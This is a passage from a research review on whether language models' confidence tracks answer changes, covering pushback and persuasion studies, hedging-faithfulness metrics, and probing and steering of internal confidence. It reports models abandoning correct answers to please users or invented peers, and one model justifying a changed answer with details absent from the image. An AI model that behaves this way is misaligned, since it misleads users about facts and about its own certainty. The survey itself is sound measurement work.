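A model can have high sensitivity even when its confidence is misplaced, as one of the study's own examples shows. Asked what type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Convex" in one sample and "Concave lens" and "Concave" in others. It stated 100% confidence in "Convex", the wrong answer, and 0% in both versions of the right one, yet its sensitivity for that question was a perfect 1.

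The experiment also tested only mild rewording. It changed the instructions around the question, for instance from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", but not the question itself. With random sampling off, the answer still differed in meaning from the one given under the default instructions in about 12% of cases on TriviaQA, 14% on SciQ, 30% on Natural Questions and 36% on PopQA.

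Rewording caused these answer changes, but neither of the study's scores covers them. The robustness score compares confidence across wordings only where the answer stayed the same, and the sensitivity score compares confidence across different answers drawn from a single prompt.

Together, the two results suggest that changing both the instructions and the answer would probably not change a model's confidence much, since changing either one alone barely does. If rewording the question has no larger effect than rewording the instructions, a typical model in the study would give about the same confidence to 1912 under one wording as to 1913 under another.

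Averages can also hide extreme cases. A 123-billion-parameter Mistral model, asked which element has the symbol Ti, gave answers with the same meaning under all ten versions of the instructions, but stated 100% confidence under five and 0% under the other five. Stated confidence changed even more often when Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence itself, and average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913.

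### Token-level confidence on unstable questions

Question-level tracking requires a different comparison, between questions with stable answers and questions with unstable ones. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, made this comparison with token-level confidence. They put each question to a model with 12 prompts and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen prompts would differ in whether the answer was right. If k of n prompts give a right answer,

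prompt sensitivity = k(n − k) / [n(n − 1) / 2]

A question that a model answers correctly with 11 of the 12 prompts scores 11/66, or 0.17, and one it answers correctly with nine scores 27/66, or 0.41. Prompt sensitivity measures how often the grade changes, so a lower score is better, unlike with Xia and colleagues' sensitivity score.

The researchers compared this score with the probability of the model's most likely option, averaged over the 12 prompts. They used a multiple-choice test of common sense and three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. In each model, the probability was higher on questions whose grade never changed than on questions whose grade depended on the prompt.

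This fits the earlier explanation that answers flip when the model is split almost evenly between two of them. But some prompts in *ProSA* did more than reword the question, giving the model a role to play or adding a line of emotional support. The score also counts a wrong answer that never changes as perfectly robust, so high confidence in that answer can be a good sign that it will stay the same even though it is wrong.

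The finding may not hold for stated confidence scores, which correlated only weakly with token-level confidence in the 30-model comparison described earlier.

### Confidence before and after disagreement

Experiments with pushback make it easy to compare a model's confidence before and after it changes its answer, because both answers are in the same conversation. But pushback is a different test from rewording, as explained earlier.

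*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models this way with GRIP, a benchmark of computer-generated images. A program draws each scene and calculates the answer from the same data, so the correct answers are known. The questions cover geometry and simple physics, such as whether a stack of blocks will tip over.

In the experiment that recorded confidence, ten models answered an open-ended question about each of up to 2,000 images, and gave a short justification and a confidence between 0 and 1. They then received three identical replies from invented peers, real replies from other models, or, as a control, only a request for a final answer. The invented peers always contradicted the model, agreeing on a wrong answer if its first answer was right and on the right answer if it was wrong.

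The table shows how the invented peers affected seven of the models. The first two columns of figures are percentages of the answers that were right or wrong at first, minus the rate in the control condition.

| Model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.3 | 84.4 | 0.917 → 0.951 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 52.3 | 89.6 | 0.871 → 0.891 |
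| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.8 | 94.8 | 0.677 → 0.671 |
| Inkling | 40.0 | 72.1 | 0.927 → 0.877 |
| Grok 4.6 | 16.4 | 77.5 | 0.823 → 0.869 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2 | 82.2 | 0.751 → 0.737 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0 | 78.5 | 0.950 → 0.957 |

Many answers changed, but mean confidence barely did. GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned more of its correct answers than any other model, yet its mean confidence rose. The largest change in mean confidence for any model in any of the three conditions was an increase of 0.079, for Claude Sonnet 5 after it received real replies from other models. The table omits Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Glimmer 30B, many of whose replies lacked a usable confidence value.

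Jawaid and colleagues conclude that stated confidence does not alert a user when the answer changes. The averages alone don't fully establish this, because they combine answers the model kept, right answers it abandoned and wrong answers it corrected. A fall in confidence on the abandoned answers could offset a rise on the corrected ones.

Still, the averages limit how large such a fall could be. Suppose GPT-5.6 Luna's first answer was right on 30% of the questions. Without subtracting the control rate, it abandoned 66% of its right answers, so these would make up about 20% of all its final answers. Mean final confidence was 0.951. Even if the model gave every other answer a confidence of 1, its confidence in the newly wrong answers must have averaged at least

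(0.951 − 0.80) / 0.20 ≈ 0.75

If its first answers were right more often than this, the minimum would be higher. So these wrong answers probably came with fairly high confidence, though perhaps below the overall average.

The paper also describes an item on which one model abandoned a correct answer and another kept it after the same three replies. Both models stated a confidence of 0.99 before and after the replies. The model that changed its answer justified the new one by describing three neighbouring holes that were not in the image. A single item can't establish a pattern, but this one shows that a model's stated confidence and written justification can both fail to reveal a change in its answer.

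High confidence after such a change can be reasonable. Agreement among three apparently independent peers is some evidence, and in this experiment the peers were right whenever the model was wrong. A model that often makes mistakes on these questions would be more accurate if it followed the peers. However, a user cannot tell from the stated confidence whether the model had a good reason to change its answer.

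The control condition is closer to rewording because nobody disagreed with the model. When the follow-up only asked for a final answer, GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 12.8% of its correct answers, while its mean confidence went from 0.952 to 0.955. These were a small share of all its answers, so even a sharp fall in confidence on them might not have changed the mean noticeably.

In a separate GRIP experiment, the pushback came from a user, in messages such as "Actually the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The rate at which models abandoned right answers, again after subtracting a control, ranged from 6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 73% for Inkling. The first answers did not include a confidence rating, so confidence after the challenge cannot be compared with confidence before it.

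### Confidence that falls before the answer flips

However, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* that confidence could fall before a model gave up its answer. They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and several from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on 1,236 yes/no questions about general facts, medicine and whether a message was hateful. They used only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% token-level confidence, so that most changes would come from persuasion rather than existing uncertainty.

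The researchers sent each model up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each message, they asked the original question again and recorded which answer the model favoured. They left this check out of the conversation so that it could not influence later turns. In one version of the experiment, the models also stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 5.

When an answer eventually changed, stated confidence started at an average of 4.2 and fell with each message until the change. Confidence stayed high when the answer didn't change. Answers with lower initial confidence were also more likely to change. Stated confidence therefore tracked answer changes on individual questions, although the changes came from persuasion rather than rewording.

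Huang and colleagues sorted the conversations by when the answer changed, which may explain much of the apparent conflict with the GRIP results. An average over all questions could hide the same pattern. The studies also used different tasks and models. The persuasion study's models are older and mostly smaller, and their confidence could decline over several turns, while the GRIP models received a single follow-up.

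A decline in stated confidence would be of limited use as a warning to someone who asks a question once. The initial confidence of 4.2 out of 5, or 84%, would probably seem firm to most people, and the decline appears only if the user keeps arguing and asks for a new rating each time. Sometimes the answer changes too soon for a decline to appear. In the smallest Llama model, 82.5% of the changes came after the first message. When a reworded question is asked in a fresh conversation, there is no earlier rating to compare with.

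Asking for confidence also changed the models' behavior. It lowered their average resistance to persuasion in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. In the condition with no added persuasion strategy, a small Qwen model's resistance score on the hateful-message questions fell from 61% to 5%, while a small Mistral model's score on the medical questions rose from 5% to 28%. Huang and colleagues suggest several explanations, which they did not test, including that the rating exposes hidden uncertainty. An experimenter who asks for confidence may therefore measure a different rate of answer changes from the one ordinary users encounter.

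### Does good calibration prevent a flip?

A model's stated confidence may be informative even if the model abandons right answers when a user objects. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. After each first answer, they continued the conversation in three separate copies, replying "Are you sure?" in one, replying "You are wrong!" in another, and asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 100 in the third.

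| Model | Right at first | Abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Abandoned after "You are wrong!" | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 | +69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 | +42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 | +39.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 | −8.9 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its correct answers when the user expressed doubt, but far fewer when the user told it it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. Confidence in the first answer is the same whichever message follows, so it could at best identify the weaker answers, but could not predict how many of them a particular message would overturn.

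The confidence score adds the stated confidence for each right answer, subtracts it for each wrong one, and divides the total by 200. Saadat and Nemzer interpret Gemini's high score as a sign of good calibration, but the score depends heavily on accuracy, and a model can get a similar score whether or not its confidence is lower when it is wrong. A model with 169 right and 31 wrong answers would score (169 − 31) / 2 = 69.0, the same as Gemini, if it always stated 100%. Gemini would get about the same score by stating 95% when right and 73% when wrong.

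The same arithmetic gives a clearer result for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 would have scored 33 by always stating 100% confidence, so to score 42.7 it must have stated lower confidence in its wrong answers. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, its average confidence must have been at least 29 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap must have been at least 24 points. Both models were therefore more confident, on average, when they were right, yet each abandoned more than half of its right answers under one of the challenges.

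The study does not compare the models' confidence in the right answers they kept with their confidence in the right answers they changed. That comparison would test whether confidence tracks answer changes on individual questions, and the design allows it because all three follow-ups start from the same first answer. It would not show how confident the models were in their new answers, because they rated only their first answers.

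Other studies of pushback measure answer changes but not stated confidence. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) combined pushback with rewording. Each of five follow-ups contained a challenge such as "Are you sure?" and a new wording of the same question. With "You are wrong", the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku on mathematics problems fell from 80.4% to 50.0%. With "Think again", it fell from 81.6% to 72.5%. The question was reworded in both cases, so the difference shows how much the tone of the challenge mattered.

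He and colleagues also estimated where accuracy would settle if the challenges continued. If a right answer becomes wrong with probability p at each turn and a wrong answer becomes right with probability q, then

long-run accuracy = q / (p + q)

This value does not depend on the model's initial accuracy. On mathematics problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash's long-run accuracy was about 12 points below its initial accuracy when its answers were challenged without rewording the questions, but only about 4 points below when the questions were also reworded. No condition used rewording alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

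A report by UNESCO and University College London, presented at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, found that pushback also affects answers about climate science. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*, all 15 models tested eventually accepted false claims. The models answered about 90% of simple questions correctly, but accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users repeatedly disputed correct answers. Eight in ten changes to a wrong answer came at the first mild objection.

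Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* presents the eight-in-ten figure as the share of all mild objections that succeeded. The first reading fits the other figures better, because accuracy would have fallen by about 72 points if mild objections had overturned 80% of the correct answers. Neither account mentions a measure of the models' confidence.

### Question-level and answer-level evidence compared

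A direct test would combine parts of these designs. Researchers would ask each question in perhaps ten wordings, each in a fresh conversation, and record the answer and the verbal confidence every time. To test question-level tracking, they would compare average confidence on questions with and without flips. For answer-level tracking, they would take the questions with flips and calculate

gap = mean confidence in the most common answer − mean confidence in the other answers

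Unlike the sensitivity score, this gap can be positive or negative. It is 0 for the bridge model that always states 90%, +0.40 for one that states 70% confidence in 1912 and 30% in 1913, and −0.40 if those two figures are reversed. With an answer key, researchers could also compare confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones.

Each study above covers part of this test, but none reports the gap for reworded questions. The table lists the studies that measured some form of confidence.

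| Study | Why answers changed | Confidence measured | Tracking tested | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Repeated sampling from one prompt | Verbal and token-level, among others | Answer-level, without direction | Verbal confidence hardly differed between answers; token-level confidence differed more |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 12 prompts for each question | Token-level | Question-level | Lower on questions whose grades changed |
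| Huang and colleagues | Persuasion over several turns | Verbal | Question-level | Lower at the start, and falling, where answers later changed |
| Jawaid and colleagues | Replies from peers | Verbal, before and after | Neither separately | Averages hardly moved, even where many answers changed |
| Saadat and Nemzer | Doubt or contradiction | Verbal, first answer only | Neither | Informative confidence did not prevent right answers from being abandoned |

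## Measurements of hedging in ordinary answers

Most people who use a chatbot never ask it to give its confidence as a percentage, so they can judge its confidence only from the wording of the reply. To find out whether that wording is informative, researchers compare how certain a reply sounds with how often the model contradicts it when they repeat the question in the same words. These studies therefore don't measure the effect of rewording.

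### How researchers score a hedge

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the method that most later studies use:

1. Split the reply into assertions. "The bridge is made of stone, and I think it opened in 1912" contains two, and only the second has a hedge.
2. Have another language model, the judge, score the decisiveness of each assertion from 0 to 1. This is the probability that a reader would give the assertion after seeing only the reply.
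3. Ask the original model the same question 20 more times with random sampling on. The assertion's consistency is the share of new answers that do not contradict it.
4. Compare the two numbers.

For a reply with n assertions, where dᵢ is the decisiveness of an assertion and sᵢ its consistency,

faithfulness = 1 − (1 / n) × Σᵢ |dᵢ − sᵢ|

Suppose a model replies "It opened in 1912", and 14 of the 20 new answers agree while six give 1913. The consistency is 0.7 and the decisiveness is 1, because the reply is unhedged, so the faithfulness is 0.7. If the model had replied "It opened in 1913", the faithfulness would be 0.3.

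A hedge would make the first reply more faithful. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a table, drawn from research on how people understand hedging words, in which "likely" covers probabilities from 55% to 70%. If the judge scores "It likely opened in 1912" at 0.65, the reply's faithfulness rises to 0.95.

Hedging too much lowers the faithfulness score just as hedging too little does. The score does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong year every time without hedging scores 1.

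A simple average over many replies would flatter a model that rarely contradicts itself, because such a model could score well without ever hedging. The usual summary is therefore cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). It sorts replies into ten groups by consistency, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and gives each group equal weight. If F₁ to F₁₀ are the average faithfulness scores of the groups,

cMFG = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F₁₀) / 10

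For a model that never hedges, faithfulness equals consistency. Its average faithfulness per group rises from about 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, which gives a cMFG of 0.5. A model whose hedging perfectly matches its consistency scores 1.

### Uninformative hedging can score above 0.5

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose hedging is unrelated to its consistency. That is correct for a model that never hedges, but other kinds of uninformative hedging score higher. The scores in the table apply when consistency is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

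| How the model hedges | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always sounds certain | 0.50 |
| Always sounds 85% sure ("very likely") | 0.63 |
| Sounds anywhere from 0% to 100% sure, at random | 0.67 |
| Always sounds 50% sure | 0.75 |
| Matches its own consistency | 1.00 |

A model that added "very likely" to every answer would score 0.63 without helping anyone decide which answers to check. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore shows that a model overstates its certainty less, but not that it is less decisive when its answers are less consistent. Researchers need to check that separately.

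### Results from 2024 to 2026

Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini and two GPT models on factual questions with one correct answer. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and their cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Hedging was warranted, because even the most consistent model had an average consistency of only about 0.8 on PopQA, which includes questions about many obscure people and works.

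Asking models to hedge helped some of them. Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on PopQA when the prompt told it to hedge if uncertain, but only 0.53 when the prompt also included examples. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness and consistency were weakly correlated. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently, and didn't hedge others that they often contradicted.

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics, science and common sense. When the models were not asked to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of five simple prompts for each dataset, the average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The exact wording of the request made little difference overall.

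Some of the low scores reflect how the metric works more than how the models hedge. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.00 on a hallucination-detection dataset, but a model can't score below about 0.2 if all ten groups contain replies. Some groups must have been empty, so a few replies could have had a large effect on the score.

The MetaFaith method adds a system prompt that describes the model as highly aware of its own confidence and gives examples of hedging language. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a basic request to hedge and 0.75 with MetaFaith, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.60 and 0.73. Human judges preferred the MetaFaith replies 83% of the time.

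The description of self-awareness played a smaller role in the researchers' comparison than their word "crucial" suggests. With only the examples of hedging language, GPT-4o mini reached 0.69, achieving two-thirds of the full gain. The examples also accounted for most of the gain in two of the other three models tested this way.

Newer models have not closed the gap. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) puts the typical score of leading models at 0.5 to 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports averages for three of them when given MetaFaith prompts: 0.61 for GPT-5, 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages use a revised score, cMFG*, because the original is sensitive to how a model's consistency is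 distributed, so they are only roughly comparable with the earlier figures.

| Study | Models | No request to hedge | With a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues, 2024 | Five GPT and Gemini models | 0.52–0.57 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Eikema and colleagues, 2025 | Three open models, 7 to 13 billion parameters | 0.52–0.53 | 0.55–0.59 |
| *MetaFaith*, 2025 | 16 models, simple prompts | 0.36–0.54 | 0.50–0.62 |
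| Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models, MetaFaith prompts | Not reported | 0.61–0.70 (cMFG*) |

Special training can raise the scores of small models above 0.8 on the revised measure, but these are not the models most people use.

### Does a hedge keep its meaning?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from most people but still use it consistently, in which case a regular user could learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. Their prompt asked for hedges where needed, with at most one per sentence. For each model, dataset and hedge, they calculated

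meaning of the hedge = average consistency of the sentences that contain it

They then used this average to predict the consistency of new sentences with the same hedge. When the new questions came from the same dataset, the predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When they came from a different dataset, the average error was 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so someone who learned how consistent GPT-5's "probably" answers are on one kind of question could badly misjudge their consistency on another.

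The meaning of a hedge depends on how hard the questions are. In eight of the 13 models, answers with the same hedge tended to be more consistent on datasets where the model was more accurate, with an average correlation of at least 0.60.

The order of the hedges was more stable than their exact meanings. In 11 models, the ranking of hedges by consistency had a correlation of 0.68 or more between datasets, but this ranking included "no hedge" as an option. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for the largest Qwen model and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but hardly changed for one small Qwen model. For most models, a reader can learn more from whether a sentence has a hedge than from which hedge it has.

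Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest prediction errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but this does not make its hedges useful. Consistency was easy to predict because it was nearly the same whichever hedge the model used. Within a dataset, the average consistencies for its different hedges, including "no hedge", typically varied by only about 8% of their mean.

Liu and Cohan analysed each model separately and did not directly compare the same hedge in two models. Still, if "probably" has no fixed meaning within GPT-5, it cannot have one across all models and datasets.

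They also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models. The hedges became less distinct from one another in all four. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the variation between them fell from 22% of the mean to 15%. Some of the improvement in cMFG from such prompts may therefore come from the models sounding less certain in general, which raises the score, and not from better choices about where to hedge.

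### Choosing words for a known probability

A model may hedge poorly because it has no usable estimate of its own uncertainty, or because it has one but chooses the wrong words for it. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) studied only the choice of words in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models lists of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods. Each model had to describe how likely the event was, using one of seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how uncertain the prediction was, using a second set of seven phrases.

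The main score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, and penalizes unused phrases. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, and its phrases closely matched the probabilities that experts assign to them. It scored only 0.37 for uncertainty, where all nine models defaulted to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data. A different measure of uncertainty raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57.

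Giving the models the summary statistics directly did not help, so they probably had trouble choosing words rather than doing the arithmetic. GPT-5.4's result for likelihood suggests that a strong model can turn a probability it is given into a suitable phrase. In an ordinary reply, it would first have to estimate how stable its own answer is.

### Do the judge's scores match human readers?

A cMFG score is reliable only if the judge rates decisiveness accurately. In the 2024 study, Yona and colleagues added hedges to 100 answers and compared the judge's average score for each hedge with a survey of the probabilities people attach to such phrases. The judge's scores generally agreed with the survey.

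*MetaFaith* ran a similar check on 300 answers. Scores from its own judge and prompt had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 scoring method. The rank correlations were 0.64 and 0.06. The judge models it lists do not include Gemini Ultra, which the 2024 study used, so this check may understate how well the original judge worked. The finding that models never hedged unless asked holds either way, because a flat statement is easy to score, but the 2024 scores for hedged replies are less certain.

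Newer models are not necessarily better judges of decisiveness. Liu and Cohan compared eight models as judges on 800 texts that people had rated for decisiveness. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, at 0.66, compared with 0.53 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Eikema and colleagues report a much higher figure for GPT-5, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with labels they assigned by hand. But the replies were easier to score than natural prose, because they came from a model the team had trained on a small, fixed set of hedges and the labels followed published correspondences between phrases and probabilities.

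*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several judges and shows them examples of hedges that people have rated. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but it can't correct an error they all share.

The judges are much better at deciding whether two answers contradict each other, which is the other half of the method. In the 2024 study, consistency scores based on the judge's decisions correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' labels.

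### What resampling can miss

Repeating a question in the same wording can reveal a near-even split between two answers, since random sampling will sometimes produce each of them, but it can't reveal a flip between wordings that each have their own stable answer. Suppose one wording of the bridge question gives 1912 in all 20 repeats, and another gives 1913 in all 20. Unhedged replies then have a faithfulness of 1 under both wordings, even though at least one of the answers is wrong.

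GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict on the Reddit quarrels between identical runs, but it did so more often on versions told from a different point of view. These were moral questions, and the results may differ for factual ones.

Eikema and colleagues asked a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model who directed *Two of Us*. With ordinary instructions, it named Bruce Beresford and did not hedge. When the instructions also asked it to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson and added that it could not be certain. Only the instructions changed, not the wording of the question, but a user who saw only the first reply would have had no warning that the answer could change.

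Yona, Geva and Matias propose that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This definition is too weak for two users who phrase a question differently, unless "asked again" includes other wordings. To test the broader definition, researchers would need to change only step 3 of the method, asking the question in 20 equivalent wordings instead of repeating one.

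None of these studies did this, or checked whether models hedge more on questions whose answers change under rewording than on questions whose answers don't. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues wrote ten versions of their instructions, but used the same version for all the repeats of a given case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva and Kim and colleagues provide the closest evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva averaged hedging over each type of alteration. Kim and colleagues recorded doubt across paraphrases but did not sort the questions by whether the answer changed.

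### How much should a model hedge?

One objection to more hedging is that a caveat on every answer carries no information. Another is that people want answers they can use. Yona, Geva and Matias acknowledge that constant hedging slows users down and can look like incompetence, especially in coding and writing.

Some argue that hedges should be selective. A long answer can flag one doubtful date or line of code and state the rest plainly. Suppose rewording the question changes a model's answer on 20 of 100 questions. A user who checks every hedged answer has to check 100 if the model hedges them all, but only 20 if it hedges just the unstable ones.

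A model could also prevent errors by refusing to answer when unsure, but it would withhold many correct answers. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, a model was wrong 25% of the time and had well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With selective hedging, the user would still get those answers, along with a warning about the doubtful ones.

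This is a good argument for selective hedging, but current models don't hedge selectively enough to benefit much from it. If their hedges barely distinguish one answer from another, asking for more of them will mostly produce the blanket caveats that critics object to. Even perfectly selective hedges would not warn readers about errors that a model makes consistently, which Yona, Geva and Matias call "honest mistakes".

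A useful hedge should also include the reason for the doubt. A user who reads "It depends on which Mill Street you mean" can ask a clearer question, and one who reads "I'm not sure of the year" can check another source. A user who sees only "possibly 1912" can't tell whether rewording the question would help.

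## Measurements inside models, and attempts to train better confidence

A model can hedge selectively only if it has a usable estimate of its own uncertainty. If it has one but its replies don't reflect it, training or a direct correction might change that. Researchers have looked for such an estimate inside open models, where they can read and change the numbers the model computes before each token.

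### Probes and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, its state at a given token is a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts something of interest, such as whether the model's answer will be right:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here the h's are the activations. Researchers fit the weights w on some questions and check the predictions on others. The weights define a direction, and activations further along it get a higher prediction. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

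Activation steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. Researchers add a multiple of the direction v to the activations while the model writes:

new activations = old activations + α × v

If stated confidence rises when α is positive and falls when it is negative, the direction influences stated confidence.

Probes can find much more information than a model states. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) asked Google's small Gemma 3 4B model 1,000 trivia questions. The model's verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, little better than guessing. The spread of its first-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.701, and linear probes had AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token.

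The gap is sometimes smaller. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and probed the larger Gemma 3 27B just before it answered. The probe's AUROC for correctness was 0.59, no better than the 0.62 of token-level confidence. These questions were more obscure than those in the trivia study, where the best probe read the activations after the answer.

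### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) examines how information about accuracy relates to information about stated confidence inside Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One probe predicted the share of 50 sampled answers that would be right, and another predicted the confidence the model would state. On new questions in Qwen, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation and the second up to 85%.

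The researchers then compared the directions of the two probes by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles, so the two probes' directions were about as unrelated as random ones.

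Miao and Ungar got a less clear result with a different calculation, in which they subtracted the average activations in low-confidence cases from those in high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. The similarity between the two resulting directions was as high as +0.26 when they prompted for confidence alone, but as low as −0.63 when they prompted for confidence and an answer.

They call this drop "reasoning contamination", but their evidence for that explanation is weak. In the combined prompt, they asked for the rating first, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

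Steering had a large effect on stated confidence. Llama's average on mathematics problems was 45% without steering, and ranged from 18% to 86% with it. Miao and Ungar used this to correct the confidence separately for each question:

1. Read the accuracy probe before the model answers, and take its estimate as the target, say 40%.
2. Look up the steering strength that produces a stated confidence of 40% on average.
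3. Apply that strength while the model states its confidence, and generate the answer in a separate run.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

Each corrected confidence is the average of 50 ratings, but a user would see only one rating. All the useful information also comes from the probe, because steering only makes the model write the probe's estimate. A developer with access to the activations could show users that estimate directly.

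Like the P(IK) score described earlier, the probe's estimate comes before the answer, so it could support question-level tracking but not answer-level tracking within one wording. The tests used held-out mathematics problems without rewording them.

### Components that raise stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They used Qwen and Llama chat models with 3 billion parameters, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and compared the model's activations just before the rating with each answer in place. They focused on cases where the model rated its own wrong answer much higher than the correct one.

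The effect came mainly from a small set of components in the middle and late layers, and this set was largely the same on all three datasets. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the model's preference for high ratings over low ones by 74% to 79% in these cases.

Steering ten components lowered ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The gains were smaller on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where ECE fell from 0.281 to 0.188 for Qwen and from 0.171 to 0.074 for Llama. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, ECE on PopQA fell from 0.647 to 0.068.

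Much of this gain probably comes from lowering confidence on all answers. Llama's Brier score on PopQA was 0.161 at the strength that gave the lowest ECE, but 0.146 at a weaker strength with an ECE of 0.063. The stronger steering matched confidence to accuracy better on average but made the ratings less informative about individual answers. Platt scaling, a simple formula that rescales stated confidence afterwards, reached an ECE of 0.008 on the same task without access to the model's internals. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a way to explain overconfidence and do not claim that it beats such corrections.

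In a control experiment especially relevant to flips, the researchers asked Qwen for Henry Feilden's occupation, and it answered "architect". They replaced this in turn with the correct "politician", the equivalent "political leader", the wrong but plausible "priest", and the absurd "board game". Across many questions, all four kinds of replacement lowered the model's preference for high ratings by similar amounts. The model favoured the answer it had given, whether or not the replacement was correct.

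If the same thing happens across wordings, a model that answers 1912 in one conversation and 1913 in another will be confident both times, because it gave both answers itself. The experiment may exaggerate this tendency, since it left out cases where the correct answer raised confidence. The researchers also reworded the request for confidence in three ways, but not the factual questions, and six to eight of the top ten components stayed the same.

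### Internal confidence and the decision to abstain

A model could also act on its uncertainty without describing it, for example by declining to answer. Kumaran and colleagues asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, recorded their confidence, and then asked again with an option to abstain. GPT-4o was right on 63.7% of the questions at first. With the option to abstain, it declined to answer 56.6% and was right on 69.1% of the rest.

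GPT-4o's token-level confidence in the first round predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, but by itself it explained only about a tenth of the variation. Verbal confidence improved the predictions in all four models, though it separated right from wrong answers less well than token-level confidence did.

To test causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards lower or higher confidence on 500 questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence led to abstention.

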